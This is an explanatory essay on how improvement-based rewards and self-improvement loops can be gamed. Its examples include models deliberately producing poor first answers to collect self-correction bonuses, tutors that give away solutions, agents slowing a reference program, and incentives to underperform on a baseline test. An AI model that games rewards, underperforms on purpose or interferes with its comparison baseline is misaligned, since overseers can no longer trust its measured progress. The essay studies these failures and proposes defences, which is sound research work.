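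Another false gain came from luck. During training, the system saved many snapshots of the player and picked the best. The chosen snapshots were 1.2 to 2.1 points better on the seeds used to choose them and 0.7 points worse on new ones. The agents then made it a rule to test every candidate on unseen seeds before releasing it.

New seeds can't reveal a mistake in the simulator. The tenth version won 24.2 percent of its simulated games, nearly double the previous version's 12.8 percent, so the system put it online. Within 32 games against people, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658. Software failures had affected 18 of those games, but the agents also found a weakness in early and middle play that the simulated test had not exposed. After retraining, the next version's rating rose again, and the player eventually reached about 15,000, which put it among the server's top 100.

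### When the development score stopped helping

A loop can also use an outside score to detect that its own score has gone wrong. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) ran a loop at Amazon that changed the training data and methods for a 30-billion-parameter model entered in a public competition on reasoning puzzles. In each round, eight agents tried different changes and measured them with an internal development score. Another agent compared the results with the public leaderboard and planned the next round.

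| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds, the development and leaderboard scores rose together. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model seemed weakest, and raised its score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The development score rose by 9 points, but the leaderboard score rose by only 1. When the loop reduced the weight of the equation puzzles, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. For the fourth round, the planning agent asked for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score. The final model placed eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader.

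Shi and colleagues present the change of plan as a discovery by the loop. It was a useful correction, but the planning agent already had fixed instructions to trust the leaderboard over the development score and to watch the gap between them. Because the loop now used the leaderboard to plan its search, the leaderboard was no longer a fully independent check. The final one-point gain comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

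*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) makes the comparison at every step. Its loop may change the score that guides the search, but it also measures each version on a fixed anchor score. It keeps a change that improves either score, as long as the anchor score doesn't fall by more than a small tolerance. That fall should be measured from a fixed reference point, because if the loop measured it from the previous version, twenty drops of 0.2 points would add up to a loss of 4 points.

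### Predictions that nobody can rewrite

Even with a sound score, a loop can redefine success after seeing the result. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a study of simulated four-legged robots finding their way around obstacles, tries to prevent this with fixed experiment cards. Each card must state in advance a prediction and what result would prove it wrong.

The researchers ran the system twice, once with and once without an adviser program that represented one researcher's preferences. The agents recorded 20 of 27 completed experiments as having disproved their predictions in one run, and 19 of 27 in the other. One experiment improved the robot's score by 2.6 points, which a keep-if-better loop would have logged as progress, but the agents recorded it as a failure because the threshold on its card was 3 points.

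The researchers built the cards because an earlier loop of theirs had drifted towards small refinements of its best result. They report no such drift here, but both versions used the cards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cards' effect.

The system also saves computing time by training each design with one seed and adding two more only if the first result looks promising. Luck in the first run can still inflate the average. If that run is 3 points too high and the other two are accurate, the average is 1 point too high. Averaging only the two later runs would avoid this.

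### The price of confirmation

The most obvious requirement for confirming a gain is a supply of fresh test items, because a gain of a few points can take several hundred of them to confirm. Those items also become a little less fresh each time a loop acts on the result.

Repeating runs can take far more compute than adding test items. A small model trains in five minutes, so a developer can easily try several seeds. In Shi and colleagues' project, every repeat was another full training run of a large model. They had one of the eight agents in each round rerun the unchanged baseline to measure noise, which used an eighth of the available runs. For AIDE², a repeat means running a whole loop again and testing its final agent on the outside benchmarks.

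The third drawback of a strict rule is that it rejects some real gains. How much this matters depends on what happens to the rejected work. Under the Ladder, a participant keeps an improvement even if it goes unannounced, so three improvements of 1 point each will together clear a 2-point margin. A loop that restores the old version after every rejection discards each improvement and never clears the margin. It could instead collect several promising changes and confirm them as a group, as Karpathy did when he tried 20 changes together on a larger model. That needs only one confirmation, but a harmful change can pass if the others in the group make up for it.

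## Rewards for improvement and the incentive to start low

If the reward is the difference between an agent's starting and final scores, the agent can gain by doing badly at first. Fresh test items can show that the final version is better than the starting one, but not whether the starting version did its best.

Suppose an agent's reward is its score on a second test minus its score on the first. If it scores 60 and then 70, it earns 10. To earn 20, it could improve enough to score 80 on the second test, or it could score 50 on the first. Lowering the first score is usually easier because, unlike improving, it takes no new ability.

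With a reward for improvement, the agent produces its own starting value, like the robot that stopped at two metres in its practice run, so it has an incentive to start low. The difference reward on the track doesn't have this weakness, because the robot always starts at zero.

### When a good result raises the next target

Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, notes that planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance. An enterprise must therefore weigh the reward for a good year against harder targets later.

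Suppose a factory can make up to 110 units a year and earns 1 point for each unit above its target, with no penalty for falling short. The first target is 100, and each year's output becomes the next year's target. If the factory makes 110 units in both years, it earns 10 points and then nothing. If it makes 100 and then 110, it also earns 10 points, with less work. If it makes 90 and then 110, it earns 20.

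Some papers call record rewards "ratchet rewards", but the factory would gain nothing from the bad year under a record reward. The record stays at 100 when output drops to 90, so the factory earns only 10 points for making 110 the year after. The ratchet effect also depends on having to repeat the work. A factory must make its 110 units again every year, whereas a robot that has reached five metres can carry on from there.

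People do hold back in this way. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. They observed substantial ratchet effects, which nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market.

### Low marks for seven-year-olds

Low baselines have been measured in English primary schools. Schools assessed pupils at age seven and again at eleven. The first assessment was the baseline for judging pupils' progress in all-through primary schools, which teach both age groups, but it was the final result for separate infant schools, whose pupils leave at seven.

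Outside markers graded the age-seven tests until 2003, when schools began to assess their own pupils. FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) found that infant schools scored only slightly higher than primary schools before the change, but considerably higher after it. According to Tes' *Are schools altering results*, the primary schools' scores dropped while those of infant schools remained stable, which counts against the obvious suspicion that infant schools inflated their results.

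Two other comparisons support this reading. When infant schools became part of all-through primaries, their apparent advantage faded. Pupils also made about as much progress between ages five and eleven in separate infant and junior schools as in all-through primaries, so the infant schools probably weren't much better at teaching.

Later results are consistent with this. FFT Education Datalab's *Why do pupils who went to infant and first schools appear to under-perform at Key Stage 4?* (2018) reports that 13 percent of pupils from infant and similar schools had high scores at seven, compared with 8 percent in all-through primaries. In assessments at the end of compulsory schooling, the two groups' averages were almost the same, at 49.2 and 48.9. FFT Education Datalab's *An early look at 2019 Key Stage 1 results* (2019) adds that infant schools' assessments were still slightly higher after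 allowing for pupils' test scores.

None of this shows that teachers meant to cheat. The assessments were subjective, and the 2015 analysis suggests that primary schools erred on the side of caution. It also notes that teachers who work with older children may have a stricter idea of what a high level means. That could explain both the change in 2003 and the change in reorganised schools, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the incentive from a difference in standards. Either way, a low baseline makes later progress look larger than it was.

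### Forgetting and relearning

Some exploring agents earn reward for learning. Each keeps a model that predicts what it will see next. The simplest curiosity reward is the model's prediction error, which leads the agent towards things it can't yet predict.

An agent that earns a point for each wrong prediction never has a reason to look away from a screen of random digits, because even the best predictor gets about 90 of every 100 digits wrong. A reward for learning progress instead equals the fall in prediction error. Once the agent has learned that the digits are random, its error stops falling and it earns nothing from the screen. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) calls this a typical approach to curiosity and cites Schmidhuber's work from 1991. Oudeyer and Kaplan later developed the idea for robots.

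Learning progress is also a reward for improvement, measured against the baseline of the agent's own ignorance. Suppose the error falls from 10 to 2, rises back to 10 when the agent forgets, and falls to 2 again.

| Rule | Learn | Forget | Relearn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in error, with rises deducted | 8 | −8 | 8 | 8 |
| Falls only | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Size of the change in either direction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
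| New lowest error only | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Under the first rule, forgetting gains nothing. Under the second, the agent can earn 8 points for every lesson it repeats, just as the shuttling robot did for every forward step. The third rule rewards the forgetting as well. *Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces* (2020) uses a measure of this kind:

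progress = tanh(|error now − error before|),

where tanh keeps the result below 1. Its system uses the number to choose which goal to practise, so a goal it has forgotten becomes more attractive. That could be useful for deciding what to revise, but the same formula would make a poor reward.

Even the first rule works only if the program measures the error while it rises. An agent might learn task A, forget it while working on task B, and then return to A. If the program measures progress only within each practice session, it never deducts points for forgetting A, and the agent earns 8 points again for relearning it.

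Neural networks do forget in this way. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) tracked an agent's prediction error for its starting position on a ten-by-ten grid. The error rose again if the agent never returned to the start between episodes, or if the episodes gradually became longer. Forgetting therefore makes familiar places rewarding again for an agent rewarded for surprise. The formulas imply that an agent could learn to forget on purpose, but this possibility is only theoretical.

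*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) compared ten kinds of curiosity reward on tasks that included unpredictable outcomes. Simple rewards for the amount of learning, such as how much the predictor's internal weights changed, could work well, but only with predictors that stopped adjusting on their own once they had finished learning. Otherwise a predictor might keep adjusting to noise, and the agent would be rewarded for each adjustment as if it were learning.

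### A deliberately bad first answer

The two-test problem arises when developers train language models to correct their own mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question and then reconsider. A correct answer earns 1 point on either attempt. The second attempt also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores on the first and second attempts and α is a weight, ideally above 1. The table uses α = 10, the value Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) chose when they tested the method in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*.

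| First and second answers | First reward | Second reward with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that knows the answer would maximize its total reward by first answering wrongly and then correcting itself. Whether training teaches it to do this depends on how credit is divided between the answers. If each answer is credited only with its own reward, a correct first answer still earns 1 point more than a wrong one. If the first answer is also credited with later rewards, the improvement bonus makes a wrong first answer worth more than a correct one.

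More generally, suppose the first score has weight w in the total. Each point lost at the start then changes the total by α − w if the second score stays the same, so starting low raises the total whenever α is greater than w.

Kumar and colleagues' results show little sign of this exploit. Their method begins with a training stage that keeps first answers close to those of the original model. On the MATH problems, first-answer accuracy was 60.0 percent with or without the bonus, while the bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6 to 64.4 percent. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the gain from first to second answer grew from 3.0 points before training to 12.2 afterwards. Of that 9.2-point increase, 7.9 points came from better second answers and 1.3 from worse first answers.

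The exploit appeared in *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then to improve that code. Without a bonus for improvement, the model repeated its first solution in 46.9 percent of cases and improved only 3.4 percent of the charts. A bonus of 0.1 led the model to produce extremely poor first versions, which the paper describes as intentional. When the first version is not rewarded, even a small bonus for improvement gives the model a reason to spoil it. The remedy was to train on several second versions of the same first version and compare their scores only with one another, so that a worse start gives none of them an advantage.

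Abbasloo and Cheng also saw models make their first answers worse during development, though they give no figures. In their method, the model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges the argument and answers again. The final reward weights seem to leave no advantage in starting badly. A correct first answer earns 1 point, and a correct final answer earns another. If the first answer and the counterargument's answer are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2 points instead. The model can therefore earn 2 points either way, but after a deliberate mistake it risks never finding the right answer. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for one model and from 27.0 to 36.9 percent for another.

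The second model reached only 32.9 percent first-answer accuracy after training with Kumar and colleagues' method. This could be a mild case of starting low, but the method also spends half its training keeping first answers close to the original model's, which would also slow their improvement.

### Teachers rewarded for a student's gain

Another kind of loop rewards one model for improving another. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe a teacher that writes practice problems for a student. Both start as copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model. The targets are problems that this model failed in all 128 attempts. For a set of practice problems X, the teacher earns

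R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before.

The teacher writes four sets of 64 problems in each round. In each trial, the student trains on one set for ten updates and then answers a sample of the hard problems. Each set gets four trials to reduce the effect of chance, and the student returns to its saved version after each one.

The teacher can't gain by weakening the student beforehand. All four sets in a round have the same baseline, so it cancels out when the training program compares them.

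The baseline, however, rises during training. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, an improved student replaces the saved one. In the training run that Sundaram and colleagues describe, the teacher's reward then dropped and recovered only as the teacher found more suitable problems. This allows for a ratchet effect, in which a teacher that planned across rounds could keep its student's gains just below the threshold and be rewarded for them repeatedly. The danger is theoretical with this method, because each update uses only the current round's reward and so gives the teacher no reason to plan that way.

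Fresh students that trained on both the practice problems and the hard problems solved 18.9 percent of unseen hard problems from MATH within 32 attempts, compared with 9.6 percent for students that trained on the hard problems alone.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with a reward that takes less compute and doesn't measure improvement. For each problem, these teachers earned 1 minus the student's success rate, or nothing if the student never succeeded. Their students reached 14.1 percent, but results varied widely. One of the three teachers produced problems that led to little or no progress, though three teachers are too few to show how often this would happen. The problems also became repetitive. On a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of problems contains, these teachers scored 10.8, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and at least 32.0 for teachers rewarded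 for the student's gain. A teacher can keep earning the reward that doesn't measure improvement by repeating one type of problem at the right difficulty, even after the repetition stops helping the student.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained tutors that talk with a simulated student about a mathematics problem. The student then attempts a similar problem. If its success rate rises, the tutor's reward is based on the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

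gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 40 to 70 percent gives a gain of 0.5. If the tutor could lower the starting rate to 10 percent, the same final result would give a gain of 0.67. But the program measures the starting rate from 16 attempts before any conversation begins, so the tutor can't confuse the student first and then be rewarded for the recovery.

This protects the baseline but not the final score. To stop tutors from supplying answers, the program hides everything the tutor wrote from the student during the final test. The student still sees its own notes, which may include text copied from the tutor. A separate model also checks whether the tutor gave away the solution or made a false statement. If the tutor did either, it receives a penalty instead of the reward. Tutors gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations without these checks and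 31 percent with them. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the checks and 0.25 with them, so the gain alone couldn't distinguish teaching from giving away the solution. The comparison used one model size and one training run for each version.

### Four ways to protect the baseline

An agent can start low by doing badly on the first test or by reporting a lower score than it earned. The table again uses the example of the agent whose real ability rises from 60 to 70 points.

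| Rule | Honest | Reports 50 at first | Does badly at first, scoring 50 | Honest, but improves to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score minus first | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Baseline fixed at 60 beforehand | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Someone else marks the first test | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Final score only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Final score minus an untouched copy's | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A baseline fixed before the agent acts prevents both tricks, as in Macina and colleagues' experiment. Abbasloo and Cheng checked their results on the same principle by giving every model the same first answers, written by the original model, and the same arguments against them. Their trained models still made better decisions about when to change an answer, so their advantage didn't depend on giving poor first answers.

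An early baseline may also count changes the agent did not cause. FFT Education Datalab's *How could Key Stage 2 progress measures be calculated in 2024* (2023) considered measuring pupils' progress from age five instead of seven. This would reduce the bias against junior schools but give them credit or blame for what happened in infant school. Scores at five are also less closely related to results at eleven.

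Having outsiders mark the first test is enough if the only danger is a false mark. English primary schools, for example, had little opportunity to lower their baselines while outsiders graded the tests. But if an agent answers badly on purpose, an outside marker will correctly record a low score. *Reception baseline research* describes a government plan to measure progress in all-through primaries from an earlier baseline, taken in the year children start school. If the schools' own staff do the assessing, they will still have an incentive to mark low.

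Rewarding an agent's final score instead of its improvement removes the incentive to start low. Sakana AI takes a similar approach, rewarding teaching models for how helpful their explanations are to a student. For a single agent that always starts from the same point, rewarding the final score is equivalent to rewarding improvement over a fixed baseline, because subtracting a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. The two rewards differ when starting points vary. A school with strong pupils would get a high final score even if it taught them nothing, which is why governments measure progress.

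Comparing the agent with an untouched copy of itself also corrects for changes in the test. If the second test is 5 points easier, an agent that hasn't improved scores 5 points above a fixed baseline. The untouched copy also scores 5 points higher on that test, so the difference between them remains zero. The agent must not be able to interfere with the copy, as a coding agent can when it slows down the reference program that its own program is compared with.

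The copy also has to be made before the agent learns to start low. If a model already does badly whenever it recognises a baseline test, its copy will do the same, and the comparison will show progress when the model merely stops holding back. This risk is theoretical too, and a developer could reduce it by giving both versions the same test without indicating which one is the baseline.
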